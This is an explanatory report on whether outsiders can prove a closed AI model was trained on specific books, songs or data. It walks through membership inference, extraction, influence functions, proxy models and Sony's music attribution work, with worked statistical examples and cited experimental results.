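# Can outsiders prove that a closed commercial AI model was trained on particular material?

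## What would an outside audit have to show?

Companies that sell access to AI models train them on very large collections of text, images or sound, and they rarely publish a list of what went in. An outside auditor, working without the developer's help, tries to find out from the finished model's behaviour whether a particular book, article, song or dataset was in the collection. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies for openness and reported an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The drop is only a rough measure, because the index changed its questions and added companies between the two editions. Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

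### How a model works and what a customer sees

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In training, the developer runs the model on many passages, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, stress that the finished weights do not store the training texts the way a database stores records. The weights determine a probability for each possible next token. For example, after "The dog barked at the", a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair". Even a model's developers usually cannot identify which weights encode a given text.

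To produce text, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and predicts again. The pick normally involves chance, so the same prompt can give different answers. If the software instead takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, the same prompt will in principle always give the same output.

Most audits use log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. It is zero if the token is certain and more negative the less likely the token is. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) gives the example of a Google model labeling a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant. "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, a probability of about 98 percent, and "Positive" has −4.8219, or about 0.8 percent. For a longer passage, auditors add up the log-probabilities of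 its tokens and usually divide by the number of tokens, so that they can compare passages of different lengths. An average unusually close to zero means the passage is easy for the model to predict, and one possible reason is that it was in the training data.

The owner of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers send prompts through a website or a programming interface and get back the output. If they get only text, they have text-only access, which many papers call black-box. If they also get log-probabilities, they have probability access, often called gray-box, though some papers call this black-box too.

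Whether a customer can get log-probabilities depends on the company and the model. Google's interface, as Dong describes it, can return the log-probability of every token the model produced, together with up to 20 alternatives at each step. However, a customer who posted *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* on Google's developer forum got these values from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from the later Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, customers can request log-probabilities only with the model's reasoning switched off. Reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that family, or in GPT-6.1 Sol, but it can in the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Anthropic lets customers reach its Claude models through software written for OpenAI's, but its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists log-probability requests made that way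 as "ignored" and the matching field in the reply as "always empty".

Probability access is also limited, because the values Google returns are for the model's own output. An auditor testing a page of a novel needs the log-probability of each word on that page, but can see it only where the word is the model's choice or one of the listed alternatives. Customers also have limited control over how tokens are chosen. Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any request to make the choice less random than the default. Commercial products also place filters between the model and the customer, and Lemley and Cooper point out that a memorized text may therefore never reach the screen.

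### Three claims that are easily confused

An author who complains that a company "used my book" may mean that the book was in the training data, that it influenced something the model wrote, or that the model can reproduce it. Each of these can be true when another is false, and each needs its own method.

Whether the book was in the training data is a fact about the past that does not depend on what the model does today. Items that were in the data are called members, and all others are non-members. Membership inference uses the model's behaviour to try to tell the two apart, typically by checking whether the model assigns a text a suspiciously high log-probability. The signal from any one text tends to be weak, so dataset inference runs the same kind of test on a whole collection and adds up the results.

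Before testing, the auditor has to decide what counts as the same item. Popular texts circulate in many copies, some with different punctuation or a missing paragraph. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, count a sequence as a member if the training data contained anything within a chosen distance of it, reasoning that a model trained on a near-copy has in effect been trained on the content. This definition is too broad for a claim about one specific file. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that standard tests cannot distinguish the presence of the exact record from that of near-duplicates, so a positive result does not prove an individual copyright or licensing claim. A newspaper would therefore need more than a high test score to show that a developer copied articles from its own site rather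 than from one of the many pages that repost them.

A book influenced a model's output if the output would have been different had the book been left out of the training data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a cat mislabelled "chair". A model trained on the photograph can learn to answer "chair" when shown it again, which a model trained without it would not do. This is the influence of an example on itself, one formal definition of memorization. An author who suspects that her novel shaped a chatbot's short story is asking about cross-influence, the effect of one example on the model's predictions for another.

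Training data attribution estimates such effects. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines an attribution method as a procedure that takes an output, the trained model and the complete training set, and returns a score for each training example. Some methods retrain the model on many subsets of the data. Others, such as influence functions, compute the scores from gradients, which measure how the model's error on an example changes with each weight. Researchers without a list of the training examples have nothing to score. Zhang, Deng and colleagues say that researchers in this position usually turn to membership inference.

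The claim that a model can reproduce a work is about the model as it currently exists. Lemley and Cooper distinguish memorization, in which the model's weights give an unusually high probability to a particular sequence from its training data, from extraction, in which an observer sees the model output that sequence. The usual procedure, summarized in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), is to split a passage in two, prompt the model with the first part and compare its output with the second. Lemley and Cooper prompted Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has released, with the opening "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and took the most probable token at every step. The model produced verbatim text from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

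A successful extraction is also evidence of membership, if one can rule out that the text was easy to guess or that the prompt gave it away. But Cooper and colleagues state that failure to extract a sequence is no evidence that it is a non-member, because models do not memorize all their training data and a given procedure does not extract everything they have memorized. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a 2026 position paper on the study of training, reviews experiments in which verbatim memorization required substantial repetition, and concludes that at scale most sequences leave no detectable trace of verbatim memorization. A novel that the developer used once could therefore be a member even if it cannot be extracted.

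A model's familiarity with a work is weaker evidence that it was trained on that work than its ability to recite it. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, reply that a model could do this without training on the books themselves, by drawing on their Wikipedia pages and other writing about them.

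### The audit as a statistical test

Zhang, Das and colleagues use the term "training data proof" for evidence meant to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a developer trained a model on particular data. They treat it as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that the model was not trained on that data. The auditor tries to show that the model's observed behaviour would be very unlikely if the null hypothesis were true.

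To define the null hypothesis, they imagine that the developer has collected a dataset containing the disputed text and tosses a coin to decide whether to delete the text before training. The null hypothesis is that the developer deleted it. The rest of the dataset is the same either way, including reviews of the text and quotations from it, and a sound test must not mistake their effect for the effect of the text itself.

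Suppose a laboratory wants to measure how well a test works. It trains its own model, so it knows exactly what was in the training data. It then takes ten poems by the same poet, five that were in the training data and five that were not, and computes the average log-probability per token for each poem.

| Poems | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|
| Members | −1.2, −1.6, −2.0, −2.7, −3.1 |
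| Non-members | −1.9, −2.5, −2.9, −3.3, −3.6 |

The members tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap. Suppose the laboratory counts every poem above −2.1 as a member. It catches three of the five members, a true positive rate of 60 percent. It also wrongly flags one of the five non-members, the poem at −1.9, a false positive rate of 20 percent. If the laboratory raises the threshold to −1.8, it no longer flags that poem, but it catches only two members. In any such test, the person who sets the threshold chooses how to balance missed members against false accusations.

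The AUC is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and it doesn't depend on choosing a threshold. Here the member scores higher in 19 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.76, where 0.5 would be guessing and 1 would be perfect. Papers often report this figure, but it averages over thresholds that no court would accept. For an accusation, the false positive rates that matter are those below 1 percent, where a test with a respectable AUC can still detect almost no members.

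An eleventh poem, whose status nobody knows, scores −1.4. The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. Cooper and colleagues estimate it from non-members alone. They count the non-members that score at least as high as the disputed item, add one, and divide by the number of non-members plus one. Here none of the five non-members reaches −1.4, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. That is weak evidence, but 1/6 is the lowest p-value that five non-members can give. To reach 0.01, the laboratory needs at least 99 non-members, all of which score below the disputed poem.

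Even with a p-value of 0.01, the chance that the developer used the poem can be far below 99 percent. Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 poems, of which 100 were in the training data, using a test with a false positive rate of 1 percent and a true positive rate of 40 percent. The auditor will flag about 40 poems that were in the training data and about 99 that were not, so most of the accusations will be false. Cooper and colleagues say their own method has the same limitation, because its guarantee holds for each candidate separately and does not limit the errors in a long list.

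The calculation also assumes that the comparison poems are of the same kind as the disputed one. If the non-members were longer, or in an older English, a gap in scores might reflect only length or style. The laboratory could ensure that the poems were comparable because it built the model. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that an outsider using membership inference to test a commercial model on ordinary published text cannot bound the false positive rate.

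### Who wants such audits

Authors and publishers are the most visible users. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright. In July 2026, three publishers challenged Google over its training material (Washenko, *Three publishers challenge Google over AI copyright infringement*, 2026). By November, the briefs on summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, were complete in the authors' case against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

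What a plaintiff has to prove depends on the wrong alleged. Most suits challenge the training itself, and those require proof of membership, meaning that each work was in the training data. A growing number complain about outputs that match or resemble a protected work, and in those the output is the main evidence. A plaintiff who argues that the model itself contains a copy needs evidence of memorization, which in practice means extracting the copy from the model. A rights holder who wants a share of revenue proportional to the value of their contribution has to show influence, which only attribution measures.

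Membership is harder to prove for people whose personal data may have been used. They care about one record, perhaps a short one that appeared only once, so they lack the repetition that helps memorization and have no large collection over which to add up weak signals. Membership inference began as a privacy attack, which is why papers still speak of "attacks". *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) presents a method for privacy audits under text-only access and warns that others could misuse it to find out whether sensitive texts were in the training data. If the worry is that strangers could get a home address or a diagnosis out of a model, extraction is the more direct test, and one success is enough to confirm the worry for the person concerned.

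Researchers who evaluate models have a different problem. They compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and *Memory Dial* (2026) cites studies on how overlap between benchmark and training data can inflate the scores. Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately disclosed the extent of this overlap. Dataset inference suits this problem because a benchmark is a whole collection, and nobody has to identify which questions leaked. Near-copies are also less of an obstacle than they are for a newspaper, because a lightly reworded question with its answer attached can spoil the test about as much as the original. But proving that the questions were in the training data doesn't show how many points they added to the score, which is again a question about influence.

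## Can training data attribution itself be run through an API?

An API (application programming interface) gives customers a closed model's outputs, but attribution needs much more. The experiment that attribution methods try to imitate shows why.

### Leaving one item out

Suppose a music model has generated a song, and a composer wants to know how much one of her recordings contributed to it. The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining. The developer retrains the model on the same data minus her recording and compares how well the two models predict the song. Researchers usually compare the loss, a measure of the model's error (for a language model, the average negative log-probability per token). If the loss on the song is 2.10 in the original model and 2.13 in the retrained one, the recording's score is 0.03. A negative score would mean that the model predicts the song better without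 her recording.

Scoring a whole dataset by removing each item and retraining takes one training run per item. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, trained a music model at Sony AI on 115,000 tracks, so they would have had to train it another 115,000 times. The scores would also be noisy, because the measured effect of removing a single item can vary from one retraining run to the next, as Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*. Researchers therefore often check an attribution method by removing a large set of high-scoring items at once and comparing the result with that of removing a random set of the same size.

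### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without any retraining. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, credits its introduction to Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang in 2017. Up to a choice of sign, the formula is:

score of item i for output z = ∇L(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(i)

With this sign convention, a positive score means that removing the item would raise the loss on the output, so the item helped the model produce that output.

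The last term, ∇L(i), is the gradient of the loss on the training item, with one entry for every weight in the model. Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient shows which way training on the item moves them.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the total training loss with one entry for every pair of weights. Roughly, it measures how sharply the loss over all the training data rises when the weights move from their trained values. Multiplying the item's gradient by the inverse of H estimates how far the weights would move if the item were left out of training.

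The first term, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the loss on the output. It converts the movement of the weights into a change in the model's error on that output. (The ᵀ is notation for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products.)

A model with a single weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Its training data are 100 numbers with an average of 5, and its loss on any number is half the squared distance between that number and the weight. Training therefore sets the weight to 5. We want to know how much a 9 in the training data influenced the model's loss on an 8. The gradient is 5 − 8 = −3 for the 8 and 5 − 9 = −4 for the 9. The Hessian is 100, because each of the 100 numbers adds 1 to it. The formula gives (−3 × −4) / 100 = 0.120. If we retrain without the 9, the weight falls to about 4.96 and the loss on the 8 rises from 4.500 to 4.622, an increase of 0.122.

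The estimate is this close because the loss of the toy model has a single lowest point and training has reached it. Deep neural networks usually violate such assumptions, which Zhang, Deng and colleagues warn makes gradient-based attribution less accurate and less stable. Size is another obstacle, since the largest model that Han and colleagues studied has 3.3 billion trainable weights and its Hessian would have about 10¹⁹ entries. Practical methods approximate the Hessian from the gradients, compress the gradients first, or leave the Hessian out and multiply the two gradients together.

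All of these methods need the weights, the gradients computed from them, and the candidate training items. The Hessian also depends on the rest of the training data. An API supplies none of this. Where a company still offers log-probabilities, a customer can use them to calculate the loss on an output, but not the gradient, which measures how that loss would change with each of the model's billions of weights. Computing the gradient requires changing the weights or working backwards through the model's internal calculations, and a customer can do neither.

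### A high score does not prove membership

Even with full access, the composer could not use the influence function to find out whether her recording was in the training data, because she could compute the gradient of the loss on any item, whether or not the developer used it. Suppose the 100 numbers in the toy example had included no 9. The formula would still return 0.120 for a 9, because it uses only the current weight, the Hessian and the number we put in. The score would then estimate how much the loss on the 8 would fall if someone added a 9. We can read the score as the contribution of a training item only if we already know that the item was in the training data.

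An experiment by Zhang, Deng and colleagues shows the same thing in a real language model, although they ran it to find out whether researchers could save money by computing attribution scores before training. They took GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released, and trained a copy of it further on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then computed scores for passages from WikiText-2 with both the original and the trained copy.

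The researchers graded the scores using the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They retrained the target model on 50 random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they added up the attribution scores of its items to predict how the retrained model would do on a test example. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' actual performance. It is 1 if the scores put the subsets in exactly the right order and 0 if they don't help predict the order.

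Scores from the copy trained on WikiText-2 reached an LDS of 0.161, while those from the original, which had not trained on the passages, reached 0.182. The original's scores were thus slightly better at predicting the effect of training on those passages. Even image classifiers with random weights produced scores well above chance. This is convenient for developers choosing data for a future model, but it is a serious problem for proving what a model was trained on. Because a model can yield informative scores for texts it has never trained on, other evidence must first establish that the texts were in its training data.

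### When only the finished model is available

Many people can download a model's weights but can't repeat its training, so they can't test how much an item contributed by retraining the model without it. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) argues that attribution in such cases should instead measure how sensitive the finished model is to the item.

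Wei and colleagues use further training as their reference method. They continue training the finished model on the full dataset, then return to the same finished weights and continue training without the item. The item's score is the difference between the two resulting models' outputs. The full-dataset run is needed because developers often stop before the weights have settled, so further training changes the model even when the data stay the same. Wei and colleagues also average over many runs because the order of the examples is random.

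Further training also takes a lot of computation, and they show that the familiar gradient formulas can approximate it. In their experiments on tables, images and text, simple products of gradients sometimes matched the results of further training well at first, but became less accurate as the training continued. Influence functions were steadier, but never as accurate as the simple products at their best.

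An author who wants a share of revenue needs to know how much her book contributed to the model, and sensitivity is only a proxy for that. Her book may have shaped the model early in training but have little effect on how the finished model would change with further training. Further training also requires the training dataset, which the developers of downloadable models often don't release.

### Substituting another model

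If the weights are secret, an auditor can try to compute the attribution scores on a different model, which Zhang, Deng and colleagues call a proxy. The auditor trains the proxy on the same data as the target and uses the proxy's gradients in place of the target's.

The paper considers several degrees of access. In the most favourable case, the auditor knows the target's general architecture (the way its parts connect) and can query it for probabilities, as with GPT-3, whose general design OpenAI published. In another, the auditor knows the architecture from a blog post or technical report but can't query the model. A customer of Suno, a company that sells AI-generated music, can only query the model. An outsider can't even query a bank's internal risk model. The paper also tests untrained models, to cover an auditor who knows the full design but can't afford to train anything.

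An auditor who can query the target can use its answers to improve the proxy through distillation, training the proxy on the data and to match the target's output probabilities at the same time. If a closed model's outputs were enough for attribution, distillation should help.

In its most detailed test, the group trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on 5,000 pictures to tell cats from dogs. They used TRAK, a standard attribution method, to compute scores on nine proxies, and measured how well the scores predicted the real ResNet-9's behaviour.

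| Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS without distillation | LDS with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, identical design | 1.00 | 0.324 | 0.332 |
| ResNet-9, wider | 1.57 | 0.324 | 0.334 |
| ResNet-9, narrower | 0.25 | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| ResNet-9, deeper | 2.28 | 0.277 | 0.270 |
| TinyResNet | 0.015 | 0.212 | 0.208 |
| Plain convolutional network | 0.055 | 0.137 | 0.118 |
| ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 | 0.105 |
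| Logistic regression | 0.0013 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.066 |

A proxy's similarity in design to the target mattered more than its size. TinyResNet has about 1.5 percent as many weights as the target, yet it did better than a plain convolutional network more than three times its size. Distillation made little difference, even though it brought the proxies' outputs closer to the target's. Two models can give nearly the same answers while their gradients point in different directions, and the attribution formulas use the gradients. This is the main reason more queries to an API don't solve the problem.

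For both music and text, proxies similar in design to the target model scored nearly the same as proxies that matched it exactly. For a six-layer piano-music model, a proxy of the same design scored 0.458 and a three-layer proxy scored 0.448. For GPT-2, an exact match scored 0.169, a compressed version called DistilGPT2 scored 0.165, and a related model with 3 percent of the weights scored 0.104.

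Knowing a model's architecture family may not be enough to choose a good proxy, although Zhang, Deng and colleagues conclude that proxies work in that case. They give "ResNet" as an example of a family, but in their own tests ResNet-18 did worse than a network from outside it. Adding three layers to the piano model lowered its score from 0.458 to 0.287. All the text proxies were relatives of GPT-2, so the text experiment didn't test what happens with a wrong guess. An auditor who knows only that a commercial model is some kind of transformer, the design on which GPT-2 is based, could therefore still choose a poor proxy. Even the exact design had a low score of 0.169.

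The group also acknowledge a weakness in the LDS itself. It tests scores against many retrained versions of the target, so it measures how well the scores describe a type of model rather than the one particular model at issue in a lawsuit.

But the largest gap between these experiments and an outside audit is that Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained every proxy on the target's own training set, and they assume throughout that the auditor has it. They defend the assumption by pointing to laws that require developers to disclose more about their data, and to APIs that let customers fine-tune a model (train it further) on data they upload. The assumption is reasonable for fine-tuning, since the customer knows what was in the upload, but that doesn't help with the developer's original training data. An auditor who had that complete dataset could look up the disputed work in it and would need no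 statistical proof of membership. The group concludes that current methods fail when only a model's outputs are accessible.

### What Sony's system does with and without the developer

In February 2026, news reports seemed to describe a way around this. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group develops tech to track original music in AI-generated songs (report)*, citing Nikkei Asia, described a Sony Group system with two modes. If the AI developer cooperates, Sony connects to the developer's model and extracts information about the training data. If the developer refuses, Sony compares the generated song with existing music and estimates which works the model used. Kyodo News' *Sony develops technology to trace origin of AI-made music* (2026) reported that composers and publishers would be able to use the results to demand compensation. Sony had not announced a commercial release.

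The paper by Choi and colleagues, to which Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the* (2026) traced the story, explains how attribution works with full access. Removing each training track in turn and measuring the effect on the generated song would take 115,000 retraining runs. Choi and colleagues instead make the model "unlearn" the generated song and measure the effect on each training track.

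First they adjust the weights to raise the model's loss on the song. A correction term limits changes to weights that matter for the rest of the music, because otherwise the model could forget much more than the song. Then they measure the loss on all 115,000 training tracks again and give the highest scores to the tracks whose loss has risen most.

The influence formula suggests why the reversal might work, since swapping the training item and the output leaves the product unchanged. For one small unlearning step, the change in a track's loss is approximately the influence formula, with the correction term replacing the Hessian. The method therefore needs the weights and the training tracks, as an influence function does. It is also still expensive, at about $250 per generated song according to Complete Music Update. One unlearning step took about 20 minutes on a high-end Nvidia H100 chip,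 and measuring the losses again took about five hours on eight of them.

To check the method, Choi and colleagues chose 40 tracks from the training data and had the model unlearn each one. A good method should rank the unlearned track first. One early version gave it an average rank of 6,616. The model had learned to pad short tracks to two minutes with silence, so unlearning a short track mostly meant unlearning silence. Once they excluded the silence from the unlearning step, the average rank was 1.0.

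This tests the easiest case, in which the model's output exactly copies a training track. Choi and colleagues had no correct answers to compare with for the 16 new songs that the model generated. In a later paper from Sony AI, *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) ran the harder test on small images. For each of 20 generated images, they used each attribution method to pick the top 2 percent of training images, removed them, retrained the model from scratch, and tried to generate the same image again. They measured how reliably this changed the images more than removing random training images did. The measure is an AUC, so 0.5 means no better than random removal.

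On three datasets, the unlearning method that Choi and colleagues had adapted for music averaged between 0.51 and 0.55. Choosing the training images that looked most like the output, according to an image-comparison model called CLIP, gave 0.65 to 0.72. The new unlearning method by Serrà and colleagues reached 0.76 to 0.90. These tests used images of at most 64 by 64 pixels, so the ranking might differ for music. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that Choi and colleagues' 2025 method identified the right songs, even with full access to the model.

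Nikkei had also suggested that the system could produce statements such as "30% of the music used by The Beatles and 10% by Queen". Complete Music Update noted that the published method scores individual tracks, and that turning those scores into percentages for artists is a separate problem. Han and colleagues found that this is difficult partly because some of the variation in attribution scores is common to all of a model's outputs. They further trained four music models on 30,000 ten-second segments, generated 480 pieces with each, and split every attribution score into a part common to all outputs, a part shared by a group of outputs, and a part specific to one. The common part made up between 1.4 and 65 percent of the variation in the scores, depending on the model and the attribution method, compared with about 0.2 percent expected by chance.

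The common part was at least partly real, since some recordings do affect nearly everything a model produces. When Han and colleagues removed the 3,000 segments with the highest common scores and retrained the models, the models predicted the original outputs less well than after a random removal of the same size. A royalty system based on raw scores would pay the owners of such recordings for almost every song, and the amount would depend heavily on the choice of method. Authors' societies in the EU have proposed payment for works that influence an output, but Han and colleagues note that the criteria for establishing influence are not yet settled.

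### Similarity is not influence

An outsider could use only the mode for uncooperative developers. The news reports don't explain in detail how it works, but such comparisons normally use an encoder, a separate neural network that turns each recording into a list of numbers so that similar recordings get similar lists. Choi and colleagues point out that the result depends on what the encoder treats as similar, which may not match how the generative model works internally. Sony AI has built an encoder called CLEWS that recognizes different versions of the same piece from 20-second excerpts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group's blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising*.

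Such a comparison uses only the two recordings, not the AI model, so it would give the same result if a human had written the second song. A generated song may sound like a particular blues recording because the model trained on that recording, on a cover version of it, or on hundreds of other songs with the same chords. The closest match in the catalogue could even be a song released after the model's training ended, which can't have influenced the model.

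A training item can also influence an output without resembling it. Han and colleagues cite earlier work on music in which similarity and influence matched poorly on average, though the two agreed on the most influential items. Some training items that sounded like the output made the model less likely to produce it. Someone comparing recordings would count those items as contributing to the output.

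Similarity carries some information about influence. In the image experiments by Serrà and colleagues, CLIP was clearly better than chance, although, as they note, such measures include no notion of causality. Choi and colleagues found that their unlearning scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores from CLAP, a general-purpose audio encoder, and 0.32 with those from another audio encoder, CLEWS. Complete Music Update took the differences as evidence that approaches with and without access to the model give very different answers. They do, but the correlations don't show which answer is closer to the truth, because nobody had established which tracks had really influenced the 16 songs.

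Yu and Liu (2026), in *TrueMuse*, tried to create a test of attribution with known correct answers. They made 648 copies of three music generators and trained each copy further on one to six clips of a particular melody, instrument, musician or genre. The copies produced 95,456 samples, and the task was to use similarity to identify the clips behind each sample. Four music encoders, including versions with extra training for this task, struggled to do so reliably, and the results varied a lot between settings.

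The test was in some ways easier than a real audit, because the right clips were always among the candidates. A record company searching its own catalogue can't be sure of that, and the search will return a closest match even if the model never trained on anything in the catalogue. The company can use a close match to decide which recordings to investigate, but to show that the developer used one of them, it needs a test that would give a different result if the recording had not been in the training data.

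## Can a test on a single text tell whether a model has seen it?

Membership inference looks for signs in a model's predictions that it was trained on a particular text. Training makes the training texts more probable, so the model should assign a text a slightly higher probability than it would have if the developer had left that text out. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities can measure the text's actual probability, but not the probability it would have had under a model trained without it. The standard scores differ mainly in how they make up for that missing number.

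### Three scores on one sentence

The simplest score is the loss, the same quantity that training reduces. For a text of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token, given the tokens before it)

The auditor calls the text a member if its loss is below some threshold. Suppose the text is "The baker hid nine silver spoons", with one token per word, and the auditor can look up each token's probability in the model under test and in a second model, the reference. The table uses made-up numbers.

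| Token | Probability, tested model | Log-probability | Probability, reference | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| baker | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| hid | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| nine | 0.04 | −3.22 | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| silver | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| spoons | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.40 | −0.92 |

The tested model's log-probabilities add up to −14.73, so the loss is 14.73 / 6, or 2.46. That number means little by itself, because "Once upon a time there was" would have a much lower loss in almost any model, whatever its developer trained it on. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) attributes the plain loss's many false positives to the fact that some texts are easy for every model and others are hard.

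Min-K%, which Weijia Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, ignores the easy words. It averages only over the k percent of tokens with the lowest probabilities:

Min-K% score = −(1/m) · Σ log p(token), over the m least likely tokens

If k is a third, the score is the average for the two least likely tokens here, "baker" and "nine", which is (3.91 + 3.22) / 2, or 3.57. The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model finds extremely improbable, and that training on the text makes those words less surprising. A single word with a probability of 0.0001 would add 9.21 to the sum. "Spoons" is easy to predict after "silver" whether or not the model was trained on the text, so it provides little evidence either way.

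The reference score compares the two models:

reference score = loss in the tested model − loss in the reference model

The reference model's loss is 3.11, so the score is 2.46 − 3.11 = −0.65. This means the tested model gives the whole sentence 50 times the probability that the reference does. "Once upon a time there was" is easy for both models, so its score would be close to zero. But the tested model may also do better because it is larger, or because it trained on more stories about bakers. A good reference model would have trained on the same kind of texts, but not the same ones. Such models are hard to find because most developers collect whatever they can from the web and end up with much of the same material.

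### Members and non-members from the same source

A fair trial of these scores needs members and non-members that differ in nothing but membership. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran one on Pythia, a family of models whose training data, a collection called the Pile, is public. The Pile comes with a test set that its makers kept out of training. The group took members from the training part and non-members from the test part, source by source, and removed duplicates between them. These are the AUCs for the largest model, with 12 billion weights:

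| Source | Loss | Min-K% | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.516 | 0.517 | 0.579 |
| General web pages | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.582 |
| arXiv papers | 0.527 | 0.530 | 0.555 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.485 | 0.495 | 0.512 |
| GitHub code | 0.678 | 0.683 | 0.559 |
| Whole Pile | 0.513 | 0.521 | 0.558 |

Except on code, these results are barely better than guessing. Two other scores did no better. One compares a text's loss with how well the text compresses, and the other compares it with the loss on slightly altered versions of the text. Even the reference column slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because Duan and colleagues tried several reference models and kept the best. They attributed the much higher scores in earlier work largely to non-members that were newer than the members.

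They also changed a small fraction of the words in some members and reran the tests. The tests classified many of these texts as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. An auditor who tests a lightly revised edition of a book could therefore miss that the developer trained on the original.

### Attacks with many reference models

These results left open whether the scores were too crude or the models retained too little. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, tried to settle this with a much stronger test than any outsider could afford. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, each with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on subsets of C4, a large collection of web text.

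Their test, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), estimates the missing number directly. The attacker trains many reference models of the same design, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so about half of the models train on any given text. The attacker then fits one curve to the losses of the models that trained on the text and another to the losses of those that did not, and checks which curve better fits the loss of the model under test on that text.

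Suppose the reference models that trained on the text have an average loss of 2.40 on it and the others 2.46, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. A loss of 2.41 from the tested model would be about 1.6 times as likely if it had trained on the text as if it had not. This is weak evidence, even though the attack has everything it needs, because the two groups' losses overlap.

The AUCs ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 with 128 reference models and target models trained once over an amount of data suited to their size. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 hardly helped. Larger models weren't consistently easier to test. The highest AUC came from a model with 85 million weights, and the one with about a billion reached only 0.553. Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members in the model with 140 million weights. Of these, 713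 were members, and the other 287 would have been false accusations.

An AUC describes a test's average performance over many texts, but an author wants to know about one. The group therefore trained 127 copies of a model with 302 million weights on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the random order of the texts. They attacked every copy with the same reference models. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.752 give or take 0.007, but many individual verdicts did. With the false positive rate set at 2 percent, the verdicts for about 18 percent of the members (texts used in training) were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning the attack classified the text as a member in roughly 41 to 59 percent of the copies. For 40 percent of the members, that share was between about 28 and 72 percent.

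A negative verdict on such a text has almost no value, because another shuffle of the same data could have reversed it. A positive verdict still has some value, because only about 0.03 percent of non-members got coin-flip verdicts. But stricter thresholds did not make the positives stable. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, about 42 percent of the correct positives still fell in the wider band. Hayes and colleagues argue that a verdict of this kind can be right without being reliable evidence about that text. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) likewise found that LiRA's scores rank items usefully, but that the small set flagged at very strict thresholds changes from run to run.

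Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well weaker tests can do in the same setting. Commercial models are far larger than theirs, so that limit may not apply to them. When they kept the training set at 8.3 million texts and enlarged the model, the attack got stronger, but commercial developers usually increase the data as well. Training on a text may also leave clearer traces elsewhere in the model. In *Neural Breadcrumbs*, Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) look for them in the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text. Customers can't see these numbers.

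### Why one pass leaves little trace

Developers usually train a large language model on its data in about one pass. A text that occurs once in the data therefore contributes to a single update of the weights, along with the other texts in its batch. Later updates change the weights again in response to other texts. Hayes and colleagues found that texts used late in training tended to be easier to detect than those used early, although text length complicated the pattern.

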